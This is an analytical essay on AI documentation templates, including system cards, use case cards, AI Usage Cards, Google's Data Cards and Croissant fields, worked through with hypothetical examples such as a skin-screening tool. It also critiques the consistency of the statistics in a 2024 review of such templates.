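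The framework is for systems that make or support decisions about people, such as bail or credit decisions. Such tools predate machine learning. In 1978, the district attorney's office in Harris County, Texas, scored defendants with seven questions, including whether they had a telephone at home, to help decide who should await trial in jail. A lawyer could read and challenge those questions, which is much harder to do with a model that combines hundreds of variables. Gursoy and Kakadiaris want auditors to examine such systems before anyone relies on them.

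The criteria come from the literature and were revised with a group of experts in law, public policy and technology. The rows of the matrix are the parts of the system. The columns are development (records of how the system was built), assessment (estimates of its quality and risks), mitigation (measures against problems) and assurance (guarantees about its use).

| | Development | Assessment | Mitigation | Assurance | Total |
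|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Model | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Code | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| System | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 56 |

The system row contains the criteria on operators' training, human oversight, monitoring, feedback and remedies for harm. A system fails the oversight criterion if no human can overturn its decisions, however low the stakes. Another criterion is that remedies should be available for unexpected harms even if nobody was negligent. Other criteria cover practices that hardly existed in 2022, such as liability insurance for AI systems and risk ratings from independent agencies.

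In 2022 the framework listed what to examine, but Gursoy and Kakadiaris left detailed instructions for judging each item to later work. They advise against adding up the results into a single score without considering the legal and social context, and suggest that a product recommendation system may not need such an extensive audit.

### Dataset questions inside a system card

Bahiru, Tibebu and Kakadiaris (2025), in *AI Data Development*, wrote instructions for five of the 56 criteria, those on how people developed the data. They divided each of the five into smaller criteria, 57 in total: 17 on the data dictionary (a description of every file and column), 11 on collection, 12 on composition, 7 on motivation and 10 on preprocessing. If an auditor used these in place of the original five, the system card would grow from 56 entries to 108, and the share that concerns data would rise from a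 quarter to 61%, although the card would still cover the same subjects.

The owner of a dataset fills in the scorecard by choosing answers from menus, and each answer is worth 1, 0 or −1. The average for each area determines its colour, which is red below 0.39, green above 0.79 and yellow in between. Bahiru and colleagues applied the scorecard to four datasets about people.

| Dataset | Data dictionary | Collection | Composition | Motivation | Preprocessing |
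|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | −1.00 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care records) | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Recidivism (about 26,000 former prisoners) | 1.00 | −0.08 | 0.85 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| BCM-A (hospital records) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

All four have a perfect score for motivation and a red score for collection, which includes the criteria on notice, consent and ethical review. This suggests that explaining why a dataset exists is easier than documenting what its subjects agreed to.

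The exact scores are uncertain. The collection score for the faces is 0.17 in the table but −1.00 in the accompanying text. The published list for that area has 11 criteria, but all the collection scores in the table are multiples of one twelfth, so the form that produced them may have had 12.

One of the composition criteria also conflicts with the purpose of a model card. A dataset loses a point if it identifies subpopulations, unless they are fully anonymised. The company behind the clinic's skin tool could lose a point for labelling skin types, even though it needs those labels to check whether the model misses more melanomas on dark skin.

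### What a system document adds and what it inherits

FactSheets and the audit framework overlap on six topics that mostly lie outside data and model cards. For the skin tool, they might look like this:

| Topic | What the document describes | Example from the skin tool |
|---|---|---|
| Components and their interaction | The models and other software in the product, and how they affect one another | The quality check rejects a photograph before the model sees it |
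| Interfaces | What the system accepts, from whom, and how it returns results | Patients upload photographs, and nurses see an ordered list |
| Deployment setting | Where and how customers use the system | Some clinics have no dermatologist on site |
| Human oversight | Who can overrule the system, and what training they have | A nurse can move a patient up the list |
| Monitoring | How the operator tracks accuracy and fairness after launch | Each month, staff compare the model's scores with biopsy results |
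| Response to incidents | Plans for breaches, complaints and harm | The clinic calls back patients whose photographs the software lost |

The boundary is slightly blurred, because a model card covers intended use and a datasheet covers maintenance. But a developer whose model other companies build into their products may never learn where it is used, and can't describe safeguards that others add later.

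A system document also covers topics from the levels below, such as consent to data collection or the model's error rates by group. These take less space if the lower-level documents already exist. The supplier attaches a datasheet or data statement for each training dataset to the FactSheet or, if there is none, answers the relevant datasheet questions in the FactSheet itself. The speech translation service has three models with one training dataset each, so the supplier could have to attach three documents or answer up to 150 extra questions, since the final datasheet has 50. With attachments, the FactSheet contains only its own 40 questions, fewer than the datasheet for a single dataset.

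The audit framework inherits from the lower levels differently, by condensing them. Six of its criteria match the datasheet's seven sections, all but distribution, and a single criterion covers whether the model has adequate documentation of the kind found in a model card. Of the 56 criteria, 29 concern data or models and 27 concern code and the system as a whole, so by this count a system document adds about as many criteria as it inherits.

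Some subjects recur at several levels, with a different check at each. An auditor looks at fairness in the training data, in the model's outputs, in the techniques for reducing unfairness and in the monitoring after launch. Good results on the first three would not show that the tool still treats patients fairly a year later, after several new clinics have joined. Fairness therefore accounts for four criteria, even though it is a single subject.

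### Use case cards

Hupont and colleagues first posted their design for use case cards in 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The draft tied a system's legal obligations to its intended purpose, and the card was meant to help providers and policymakers judge the level of risk. The same system can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Hupont and colleagues give the example of a model that detects objects in pictures, which can help a car recognise pedestrians or help the authorities count people at a demonstration.

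A use case card consists of a table and a diagram. The diagram shows who interacts with the system and for what purpose, and follows the Unified Modeling Language, a long-established standard for drawing software designs. In the table, the provider describes the context and scope of the use in at most 100 words each, and lists the users, other people affected, the normal course of events, what might go wrong and foreseeable misuses. Three more fields concern legal risk: the type of product, the area of application, and whether the system is a safety component, meaning its failure could endanger people or property. None of the seven earlier methods in the comparison covered the type of product or whether the system is a safety component.

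One of the worked examples is an app that describes a scene aloud to people with visual impairments, such as by saying that there are four people in the room and the one on the left is John. As an aid for disabled people, the app would not have been high-risk under the draft law, but recognising John requires face recognition, which put it in a high-risk area. Hupont and colleagues conclude that a provider who wanted to avoid the high-risk category would have to remove face recognition. A card about the face recognition model alone would not lead to this conclusion, because it would not describe what the app is for.

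The misuse field can matter even for a trivial product. Another example card describes a camera that takes a picture once everyone is smiling. A workplace had installed a similar system that let employees open the front door or print documents only if they smiled at a camera.

Eleven people with experience of AI policy evaluated three of the cards. Their ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 for how easy the examples were to understand and 3.8 for whether the cards contained enough information to assess risk. Some still confused the system with its use cases. This was a small test with well-informed readers, and Hupont and colleagues planned another with providers and users.

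*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) proposes four cards, which cover the use case, data, model and operation, in that order. In the use case card, the developer also has to explain why a solution without AI would not be enough, a requirement that came out of discussions with certification bodies. For the skin tool, the company might have to explain why a short questionnaire about the mole would not sort patients well enough.

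### AI Usage Cards

Users fill in an AI Usage Card to describe what they did, while a use case card describes what the provider intends. *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared*, the AI Usage Cards project's own overview of ten types of document, lists the AI Usage Card as the only one that end users complete. In their 2024 review, Stefan Arnold and colleagues also separate the two, grouping use case cards with the system templates and leaving AI Usage Cards as the only entry at the level of use.

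Wahle and colleagues compare their three principles, transparency, integrity and accountability, to the legs of a chair. Integrity includes checking the result for errors, bias and copied ideas. If a researcher discloses the use of AI and accepts responsibility but checks nothing, readers know where the text came from, but the text may be wrong. If nobody takes responsibility, readers use the work at their own risk, even when the researcher has disclosed the use of AI and checked the result.

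The template follows the stages of research. It has 26 task fields, from finding ideas to cleaning data, and in each the researcher can state whether AI produced something new, revised existing material or compared several items. Other fields cover the project, the models and their versions, ethical questions, and the authors' approval.

Suppose that a doctor at the skin clinic writes a paper on whether the tool has shortened waiting times, and uses a chatbot for some of the work. A short card, with the fields grouped by principle, might look like this:

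| Principle | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Project | Waiting times for urgent skin patients before and after the sorting tool |
| Transparency | Model | Name and version of the chatbot, dates of use, link to its model card |
| Transparency | Coding (new) | Wrote a script that calculates waiting times from appointment records |
| Transparency | Writing (revised) | Shortened the abstract |
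| Transparency | All other tasks | Not used |
| Integrity | Steps against errors | The author calculated 50 waiting times by hand, found that the script counted cancelled appointments as visits, and corrected it |
| Integrity | Steps against harm | The chatbot received column names but no patient records |
| Integrity | Approval | The author has checked and accepts all AI-generated content |
| Accountability | Contact | The doctor's name, clinic and email address |

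The entry on errors is the most valuable because it shows a reviewer what the doctor checked and what went wrong. Writing only "output checked" would have filled the field without helping anyone. The card that Wahle and colleagues completed for their own paper gives rather little detail of this kind. It discloses that they used ChatGPT to get ideas for the cards' name, compare versions of their theoretical model, and draft an abstract that they discarded. But they answered only "Yes" when asked whether they had verified and agreed with the AI-generated content. They acknowledge that the process depends on honesty.

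### Why a usage card can be short

Use has the widest context of the four levels because it involves the purpose of the work, the institution, the people affected and what happens to the output afterwards. Yet usage cards are typically one or two pages long, according to the project's website, AI Usage Cards, while system cards run to 30 to 60 pages or more, according to the site's overview of frameworks. Wahle and colleagues estimate that a researcher can complete a usage card in less than five minutes.

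The main reason is that a usage card covers only one actual use. The supplier of a chatbot has to consider students, doctors, programmers and criminals, and test for the problems each might cause, whereas the doctor only has to report one script and one abstract. In the online form, the doctor selects the kinds of work that involved AI and then sees detailed questions only about those. In Wahle and colleagues' own card, 23 of the 26 task fields contain only "Not used".

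The card's model field has room for a link to a model card, so the doctor doesn't need to describe training data or safety tests, and usually couldn't. But neither document can replace the other. AI Usage Cards points out that a journal editor who reads the supplier's system card learns what the tool can do in general, but not what the author did with it or how the author checked the output.

The short form suits research papers better than the clinic's daily work. If the clinic closes low-scoring cases without a doctor's review, a reader would want to know who approved that rule, how often it has failed and how patients can object. Wahle and colleagues call for extreme caution in medicine and law. They also let institutions write their own questions, with more detail for a dissertation than for a short paper. A usage card for the clinic could therefore be much longer than one for the doctor's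 paper, even though both describe a single use of AI.

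## The Data Cards template of 2022, and why some datasets need more documentation

Google's Data Cards template covers 31 topics, far more than most other dataset forms. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe in *Data Cards* how they developed it and what happened when teams at the company filled it in. The template had to work for every kind of dataset in a very large company, whereas an AI Usage Card covers one person's use of a tool.

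### How the template came about

Pushkarna and colleagues spent 24 months on the project and worked with 12 teams that had datasets to document. The teams had between four and more than 20 members. Together they produced 22 cards for image, language, tabular, video, audio and relational data (linked tables). Many questions recurred across cards, so the researchers merged them into one template with 31 themes. They moved most questions that suit only one kind of data, such as video, out of these themes and into separate blocks that a team could add.

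The researchers then surveyed 191 people in the company to find out which themes mattered to whom. They used a method called MaxDiff, in which people see a few items at a time and pick the most and least important. The answers varied with the type of data and the respondent's job. Pushkarna and colleagues used the results to improve the design but left the rankings out of the paper, so outsiders can't tell which themes matter least to an engineer or a lawyer.

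They also brought together 30 experts from 16 teams for a three-day study. None could name an example of excellent documentation, although they quickly came up with bad ones. Participants across the studies complained that documents meant to make AI transparent were hard to understand because they used too much technical language and assumed too much knowledge.

### The 31 themes

The themes fall into nine rough groups.

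| Group | Themes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 4 | Publisher, funding, reasons for creating the dataset, intended applications |
| Access and rules | 3 | Access restrictions, retention and deletion, legal compliance and licences |
| Versions | 3 | Updates, maintenance status, differences between versions |
| Contents | 6 | Type of data, features, missing attributes, typical and unusual examples, statistics, known patterns such as biases |
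| Origin and processing | 4 | Original sources, collection, cleaning, technical infrastructure |
| Labels and checks | 4 | Ratings, labels, validation, rules for settling disagreements between labellers |
| People | 2 | Human attributes, fairness evaluations |
| Use | 3 | Safety, combination with other data, past uses and results |
| Help for the reader | 2 | Definitions of technical terms, specialist knowledge needed |

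According to Pushkarna and colleagues, these 31 themes "comprehensively describe any dataset". The project's public repository, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Nanas's *Data Cards Playbook* (2021), also describes the template as suitable for any possible dataset. The template has so many themes because it has to cover everything from sensor readings to photographs of people. Pushkarna and colleagues expect that some themes will matter little for some datasets, and they acknowledge that no single template captures the nuances of every dataset.

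The template has so many themes partly because it divides topics finely. It treats ratings, labels, validation and the rules for settling disagreements as four themes, while the datasheet by Gebru and colleagues covers cleaning and labelling together in one section of four questions. Updates, maintenance status and differences between versions could easily have been one theme instead of three.

Even so, consent is not one of the 31 themes, and the template has no field specifically for it, although the datasheet's much shorter list includes it. Pushkarna and colleagues treat consent as a topic that spans a dataset's whole life, and use it to illustrate a method for generating extra questions. A team asks who, what, when, where and why about each of five stages, from the dataset's origins to its use and to single examples from it. For consent, the paper's table has 21 cells with prompts, on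 matters such as who set the terms, when people can withdraw and what happened if somebody agreed only in part. But a team gets these prompts only if it thinks to apply the method to consent.

### Telescopes, periscopes and microscopes

Pushkarna and colleagues recommend breaking each new theme into at least three questions of increasing detail, which they name after optical instruments. Their example is the theme of sensitive human attributes. For the clinic's skin photographs, the answers might look like this:

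| Level | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Which sensitive human attributes does the dataset contain? | Age; other: skin type |
| Periscope | Did the creators collect each attribute on purpose, or could someone infer it from the data? | They recorded age and skin type on purpose. Some photographs also reveal the patient's sex. |
| Microscope | Why does the dataset include these attributes, and how might that affect its use? | The company needs skin type to check for missed melanomas. Dermatologists estimated it from the photographs, which is less reliable in poor light. |

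Telescope questions apply to almost any dataset, and creators can answer many of them by ticking boxes. The answers help someone search through hundreds of cards, and they determine which further questions are relevant. Periscope questions cover details such as size, sources and statistics, so software can often answer them more accurately than a person.

Microscope questions are about decisions and assumptions that a reader can't see in the data. Teams found them the hardest because they had to put into words what they knew but had never written down. These answers were also the most useful for judging risks and for improving the dataset. Telescope questions were easy to answer, but readers learned relatively little from the answers.

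A form could therefore cover all 31 themes with 31 tick-box questions and still be of little help. In the skin example, answering the telescope question takes seconds, but answering the microscope question might require talking to the dermatologists who estimated the skin types, perhaps years later.

The levels also determine the layout. Related questions share a row, and detail increases from left to right, so a manager can read down the left side for an overview and an engineer can read across a row for more detail.

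### What makes a completed card grow

Every Data Card starts with the same 31 themes, but some completed cards are much longer than others. The template's instructions suggest that this is mainly because some sections apply only to certain datasets and some blocks may need to be filled in more than once.

Conditional sections apply only to datasets with a certain property, like the questions that datasheets let creators skip. In the template that Pushkarna and colleagues attached to their April 2022 draft, creators complete the annotations section only if people or software labelled the data, and the transformations section only if they altered the raw data. The section on human attributes has no such instruction, but if creators tick no attributes in its first question, they have nothing to enter in the remaining fields.

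A repeated block is a set of fields that creators fill in again for each item of a kind. For example, the template has instructions to duplicate the table of statistics for every human attribute, and the description of the labellers for every type of annotation. The length of a completed card is then roughly:

**total fields = universal fields + fields in the conditional sections that apply + (repeated fields × number of items)**

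This formula summarizes the template's instructions and does not appear in the paper. The counts below exclude the card's opening summary and the glossary and free notes at the end. The fields on sampling, and a few on the people who validate data, come from Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook*, a later web version of the template.

| Part of the template | Applies if | Fields completed once | Repeated fields |
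|---|---|---|---|
| General | Always | 64 | 12 per source |
| Human attributes | The data contains any | 2 | 5 per attribute |
| Annotations | People or software labelled the data | 1 | 4 per type of annotation, or 9 if people did the labelling |
| Transformations | The creators altered the data | 1 | 5 per transformation |
| Validation | The creators checked the data | 1 | 2 per method, or 7 if people did the checking |
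| Sampling | The data is a sample of something larger | 1 | 2 per method |
| Machine-learning results | The dataset is mainly for AI | 1 | 4 per model |

Four less common conditions, such as the creators planning another version, add two fields each. Since every dataset has at least one source, all cards share 64 + 12 = 76 fields.

A hypothetical factory records the temperature and vibration of its pumps for a year, for maintenance, and later decides to publish the readings. The data comes from one source, no one has labelled it, and it contains nothing about people. The only transformation is that an engineer filled gaps where a sensor had failed.

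The second dataset is one of the paper's two case studies. Google researchers took photographs from Open Images, a large public collection, and had annotators draw a box around each person and label the person's perceived gender and age. Other researchers can use the labels to test whether software detects some groups of people less reliably than others. The dataset has one source, one method of sampling, two human attributes and three types of annotation: boxes, gender and age.

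| Fields | Pump sensors | Photographs of people |
|---|---|---|
| General, completed once | 64 | 64 |
| Sources | 12 | 12 |
| Human attributes | 0 | 2 + (5 × 2) = 12 |
| Annotations | 0 | 1 + (9 × 3) = 28 |
| Transformations | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 |
| Sampling | 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Machine-learning results | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 82 | 120 |

The photographs need almost 50% more fields than the sensor readings, but the difference in themes is smaller. Of the 31 themes, 26 apply to the pumps. The exceptions are ratings, labels, labellers' disagreements, human attributes and fairness. If the researchers had also asked people to label perceived skin tone, the photographs' card would have gained 14 fields (5 + 9) but no new theme.

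These totals give only a rough idea of the work. The factory could answer several fields about sensitive data with "none", while a single field on the risks of gender labels may take a paragraph. Creators also leave things out. The published card for the photographs is five pages long and dates from 2021, before this version of the template. It describes the labellers as paid workers in India but does not give their languages or genders.

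The template's later web version also raises the count, because it has six fields instead of three for the detailed breakdown of each transformation. The added fields cover remaining risks, human oversight and other considerations. They would bring the factory's card to 85 fields without any change to the dataset.

### The unknown ages

The team behind the photographs made its Data Card only after finishing the dataset. Internal reviewers recommended one while checking whether the project met Google's AI principles. The team already knew most of the answers, but they were spread over several documents, and collecting them took a few days.

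The team reported in the card that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". The reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable, so they asked how labellers had decided when to choose "unknown". High shares of "unknown" labels were fairly typical of such datasets, and the team attributed the share in this one to small boxes. About 30% of the boxes covered less than 1% of the picture, often because the person was far away or partly hidden.

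The template had no place for this explanation, so the team added a custom section on box sizes. Of the boxes with both gender and age unknown, 48.5% covered less than 1% of the image, compared with 17.2% of those with both known. A developer who tests a person detector only on people with known ages would therefore test it mostly on larger, easier figures.

According to the card, labellers who were unsure between two age groups were told to choose the older one. The gender label for anyone labelled "young" is always "unknown". This rule, rather than difficulty judging the picture, accounts for 28,806 of the 179,612 unknown gender labels.

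Pushkarna and colleagues describe the dataset as 100,000 boxes over 30,000 images, but the card lists 454,331 boxes and 100,000 images. The paper's figures probably cover only the additions, since almost 100,000 of the boxes were new and 30,474 images contained at least one new box. The card also lists the share of unknown ages as 42%, which makes its four age percentages add up to 101.7%, but the share calculated from its own box counts is 40.2%. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend automating statistics like these, which would probably have prevented the mistake.

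### Twenty hours for a translation dataset

The second case study began when a Google team noticed that some models inferred people's gender from their names. Earlier training data had too few names that came from outside America or were uncommon in English. The team therefore built a geographically diverse dataset of Wikipedia biographies to test translation software.

Writing the Data Card took about 20 hours, far more than Bender and Friedman estimated for writing up a data statement. It also led the team to reconsider how it had selected and reviewed the biographies and to change some design decisions, which delayed the project further.

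The main difficulty was gender. Experts who discussed the card with the team pointed out that it is hard to establish from a biography. The team settled on perceived gender, based on words such as pronouns, and labelled each biography "masculine", "feminine" or, if it described a group, "neutral". The team also explained in the card why the dataset did not include non-binary people. Without these definitions, a developer might have treated the labels as facts about how people identify.

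Some of the discussions about the card were about the dataset itself, and the team noted that this feedback would have been useful at the design stage. In both cases, leaving the card until last made it seem like much more work. But the evidence that cards improve datasets is anecdotal. The two teams worked with the template's designers, and no comparison team went through the same reviews without a card.

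### A text corpus with many sources

Training data for language models can require even more documentation, mainly because it combines so many sources. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) documents one such text collection. It follows the questions of Gebru and colleagues instead of the Data Cards template, but it also has repeated blocks, with separate answers for each source.

The whole collection has 211,043,181 documents and a size of 825.18 GiB, but its sources differ greatly. Books3, a collection of books, makes up less than 0.1% of the documents but 12% of the data, because an average book takes up about 540 KiB and an average web page about 4 KiB. The creators also selected data differently for each source. The Pile contains every article that was in the medical archive PubMed Central in June 2020, but only a tiny, heavily filtered part of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A single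 answer about how the creators selected the data could not be correct for both.

Licences vary by source as well. In *The German Commons* (2025), a collection of openly licensed German text, 33.4% of documents have licences that require attribution, but these documents contain only 20.4% of the tokens. Another 30.6% of documents, with 4.7% of the tokens, have copyleft licences, which require anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms. A developer would want the share of documents to see how many carry an obligation, and the share of tokens to see how much text would be lost without them.

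*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which documents another openly licensed collection, describes its sources in ten groups, from scientific writing to transcribed audio. Its appendix includes a list of sources about ten pages long and a section on why software can't always detect licences reliably, so a person has to do at least some of this work.

Creators also filter the text, and each filter needs its own explanation. The four-stage pipeline in *MixtureVitae* (2025) selects text with suitable licences, removes sexual abuse material and offensive language, improves quality and reduces duplication. These filters affect whose writing remains. For example, a filter based on a list of offensive words may also remove text by people who discuss insults they have received.

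*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some documents in common training collections include personal information such as email and IP addresses, and that over half have at least one duplicate. Duplicates make deletion requests harder to honour, because removing one copy may leave others. In the German collection, personal information occurred mostly in web sources and economics texts, so this also varies by source.

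Most people who wrote these texts or appear in them never agreed to their use for training, and the creators of a corpus usually can't contact them. Open licences solve only part of this problem, because a copyright holder can license a news article without the consent of the people named in it.

Suppose a team documented a corpus like this with the Data Cards template. It has seven sources, about as many as the largest and best-known parts of the Pile, takes a sample from one of them and applies four filters. The draft template lists twelve human attributes by name, from race to professional experience, and a corpus of this size would reveal all of them about somebody. The count would be:

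- 64 general fields
- 12 × 7 = 84 fields on sources
- 1 + (5 × 4) = 21 on transformations
- 2 + (5 × 12) = 62 on human attributes
- 3 on sampling and 1 on machine-learning applications

The total is 235 fields, nearly three times as many as for the pump sensors, even though no one has labelled anything. The team could not properly answer many of them. The field on distribution, for instance, would require the team to know the religions of the people behind some 55 million web pages. Google's later web version names only seven attributes, which would reduce the total to 210. It no longer lists race, ethnicity, sexual orientation, religion or disability, so a creator would have to enter them under "Others".

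### Croissant's responsible-AI fields

By contrast, Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, has a fixed list of fields. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) count 30 in version 1.1. Ten are core fields, such as name, description, creator and licence. The other 20 are responsible-AI fields, which cover collection, annotation, processing and impact. They include the period of collection, missing data, how the creators replaced missing values, the analysis of annotations, suitable uses and limitations.

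Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three major platforms for sharing datasets, support Croissant. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required the responsible-AI fields for all dataset submissions in 2026. The list is fixed, so a set of pump readings and a collection of faces have the same 30 fields, and if one needs more documentation, its answers have to be longer.

Arda and colleagues found that 602 papers introducing datasets contained information for an average of 19.2 of the 30 fields. Papers on question-answering datasets covered the most fields (21.0), and those on robotics datasets the fewest (17.7). In the 102 papers that people checked, 35.6% of the responsible-AI fields had no answer, compared with 11.9% of the core fields.

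This gap probably overstates how much dataset creators left out. Fewer than a quarter of the papers explained how the creators replaced missing values, but some datasets have no missing values to replace. Arda and colleagues mark a field as empty whenever the paper does not cover it, whatever the reason. Their count also excludes information that appears only in a dataset's card. In a template with conditional sections, an absent section can indicate that the topic does not apply.

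Arda and colleagues also tested whether AI could fill in the fields from the papers. The best of their 24 systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single pass over the whole paper, and it beat more elaborate systems that split up the task. All the systems had the most trouble with responsible-AI fields that need long answers drawn from several parts of a paper. These fields resemble the microscope questions in Data Cards.

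### Copied cards, deleted questions and "N/A"

A long template has drawbacks even when much of it is conditional. Pushkarna and colleagues observed more than 18 people who created and maintained Data Cards, and interviewed ten to check their observations. Many of the creators copied a finished card for a similar dataset and edited it instead of starting from the blank template. This was quicker, but it carried over answers that were wrong for the new dataset. An error in the first card could also spread to every copy.

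Creators also deleted questions that seemed irrelevant and sometimes reworded others. These changes may have suited one dataset, but the next team to copy the card could not recover a deleted question it needed. If the factory deleted the section on human attributes and a colleague reused the card for recordings of workers' voices, the colleague might never see the questions about age or language. The copies also became harder to compare with each other and to update when the original template changed.

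Some creators wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer, but a reader would normally take this to mean that the question does not apply. For the photographs, "N/A" in the field on known biases could mean that there are none, that nobody looked or that the team could not agree. The readers whom Pushkarna and colleagues consulted considered known gaps as important as known facts, and wanted to be able to tell whether information was unknown or the company had withheld it. Teams that wrote several cards gradually became better at making these distinctions clear.

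Two reviewers who did not know the dataset checked each new card, but at first their comments were often too speculative to act on. Pushkarna and colleagues then gave reviewers five criteria: accountability, usefulness, quality, consequences of use, and risks and recommendations. Reviewers rated the card on each from "poor" to "outstanding", cited evidence and suggested a next step. Their comments became more specific. For example, one reviewer wrote that the card explained how to get the data but not the function of the model the data was meant to test.

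Pushkarna and colleagues do not report how often these problems occurred. All the teams worked at one company and filled in the template as a shared text document. An online form could prevent some of the deletions by hiding sections that don't apply and keeping them available for the next user. Google Research now describes the 2022 Playbook as a historical example that may not reflect current approaches to Data Cards.

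## The 2024 review that counted dimensions at each level

Stefan Arnold and colleagues, from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and the engineering company Schaeffler, published a literature review in June 2024. They concluded that documentation usually broadens from data to models to systems, and that a few complicated datasets need far more documentation than the rest. The broadest data form in their review has 31 dimensions, and Google's Data Cards template has 31 themes. If those dimensions are the Data Cards themes, the number is not evidence that complicated datasets need more documentation, because Google designed the template for every dataset.

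### The search and the five features

Earlier research on AI documentation had relied mostly on surveys and interviews, so Stefan Arnold and colleagues set out to quantify the templates. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for four phrases in titles, abstracts and keywords: "AI documentation", "data cards", "model cards" and "system cards". They accepted journal articles and conference papers from 2018 onwards, the year Bender and Friedman proposed data statements. Each publication had to contribute a checklist for making AI more transparent or accountable and meet basic expectations of rigour and relevance. The reviewers also followed citations to and from the publications they found.

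These phrases favour templates whose designers called them cards. "Datasheets", "fact sheets" and "usage cards" were not among the search terms, although the review includes templates with those names. It does not cite the audit framework by Gursoy and Kakadiaris, even though its title begins with "System Cards".

The reviewers recorded five features of each template.

| Feature | How they coded it | Result |
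|---|---|---|
| Scope | Data, model, system or usage | 41%, 37%, 19% and 4% |
| Dimensions | Number of topics in the template | Mean 7, standard deviation 3 |
| Audience | Developers, decision makers, compliance officers or end users | Mostly developers (61%) |
| Multimodality | Whether the template suits several kinds of data, such as tables, images and text | 85% do |
| Automation | Whether people, software or both fill in the template | 78% people, 15% both, 7% software |

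Four of the features are categories, and a reader can guess fairly well how the reviewers assigned them. The number of dimensions is harder to reconstruct. Stefan Arnold and colleagues give operational parameters, technical specifications and ethical considerations as examples of dimensions. These are about as broad as the headings in most templates. But they don't explain how they divided a template into dimensions or list the count for each publication, and they don't describe a second person repeating the counts to check for agreement. Other researchers therefore can't check the averages directly, though they can check whether the published figures are consistent with one another.

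### The averages and the reviewers' explanation

Across all levels, the templates had an average of 7 dimensions, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 3. The averages of 5 for data, 7 for models and 8 for systems exclude outliers. Only one publication, on AI Usage Cards, covered usage, so the review reported no trend for that level.

Stefan Arnold and colleagues attribute the rise to complexity. A model card has to describe the model's architecture, training procedure, performance figures and operating characteristics, so it needs somewhat more topics than a data card. A system includes both data and models, and its developers also have to describe interfaces and deployment.

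Data templates covered the fewest dimensions on average but varied the most, with some covering up to 31. The reviewers infer that a few dimensions are enough for many datasets, while "the complexity and specificity of certain datasets" require much more extensive documentation.

This explanation relies on the number of topics in a blank form as a measure of a particular dataset's needs. But a form can be long because its designers had a difficult dataset in mind, wanted it to suit every dataset, or liked to divide topics finely, and readers can't tell which of these reasons apply from the count alone.

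### The size of the sample

The reviewers report a final sample of 39 publications, but the counts leading to it are inconsistent. The search returned 48 publications and the reviewers excluded 21, which leaves 27. Yet they report that 32 remained after they compared the full texts with their criteria, a step that could only have removed publications. Seven more from the citation search bring the total to 39.

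The percentages for scope suggest that the statistics cover only 27 templates:

| Level | Reported share | Number out of 27 | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 41% | 11 | 40.7% |
| Model | 37% | 10 | 37.0% |
| System | 19% | 5 | 18.5% |
| Usage | 4% | 1 | 3.7% |

The reviewers state that the usage level contains one publication, which makes up 4% of the sample only if the total is between 23 and 28. In that range, 27 is the only total for which a whole number of data templates rounds to 41%. The results for automation also fit 27 templates (21, 4 and 2), but not 32 or 39.

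The reference list also supports the smaller number. It has only 37 entries, so it could not contain 39 reviewed publications. Eleven are about research methods, AI ethics in general or how people use documentation. The other 26 propose a template or a related tool, which is close to the 27 implied by the percentages.

The mistake may be only in the description of the search, in which case the averages would still be correct. But they would rest on less evidence than the review suggests, especially for systems, where the average of 8 comes from five templates. It is unclear which five these are, since the written summary describes only three system templates: FactSheets, an interface description and use case cards. The summary also discusses 11 publications under models, one more than the percentages imply, so the reviewers must have classified at least one differently in their statistics.

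With so few templates, adding or removing one can change an average considerably. For example, the framework by Gursoy and Kakadiaris, which the reviewers did not include, has a matrix with 4 rows and 56 criteria. Including it would have lowered the system average from 8 to 7.3 if they had counted the rows, or doubled it to 16 if they had counted the criteria.

### How firm the rise is

The calculations that follow are not in the review. They use the published averages as given and assume 11 data templates, 10 model templates and 5 system templates, as the percentages imply.

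Data templates have a lower average than model templates only if the outlier is excluded. If the reviewers removed one data template with 31 dimensions, the other ten averaged 5 dimensions, or 50 in total. Including the outlier gives 81 dimensions across 11 templates, an average of about 7.4. That would be higher than the average of 7 for model templates but lower than the 8 for system templates.

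Leaving out an extreme value is reasonable when describing a typical template, but a median, the middle value when the counts are in order, would have done this without removing anything, since a single 31 would hardly affect it. The medians might well rise from level to level, but nobody can calculate them without the individual counts.

The overall standard deviation of 3 also seems to leave out the template with 31 dimensions. With 27 templates averaging 7 dimensions, that one template would make the standard deviation at least 4.7, even if the other 26 all had the same number. With 39 templates, it would be at least 3.9. The reviewers mention removing outliers only for the averages at each level, so they must have either removed them for this figure too or made a mistake.

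The next question is whether differences of one to three dimensions could be due to chance. A standard error indicates how much the difference between two averages would typically vary if one drew other templates of the same kind. Researchers usually want a difference of at least about two standard errors before they rule out chance. If the standard deviation is 3 at each level and the data group excludes the outlier, the results are:

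| Levels compared | Difference in averages | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and models | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Models and systems | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Data and systems | 3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

None of the differences reaches two standard errors. The one between data and systems comes close, so there may be a real rise from the lowest level to the highest. The difference between models and systems could easily be due to chance. With this much variation, a difference of one dimension would reach two standard errors only with about 72 templates at each level, many more than the review found in total.

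On the same assumptions, the level accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the number of dimensions, and the rest is among templates at the same level. Knowing that a template describes a model, for example, is of fairly little help in predicting how many dimensions the template has.

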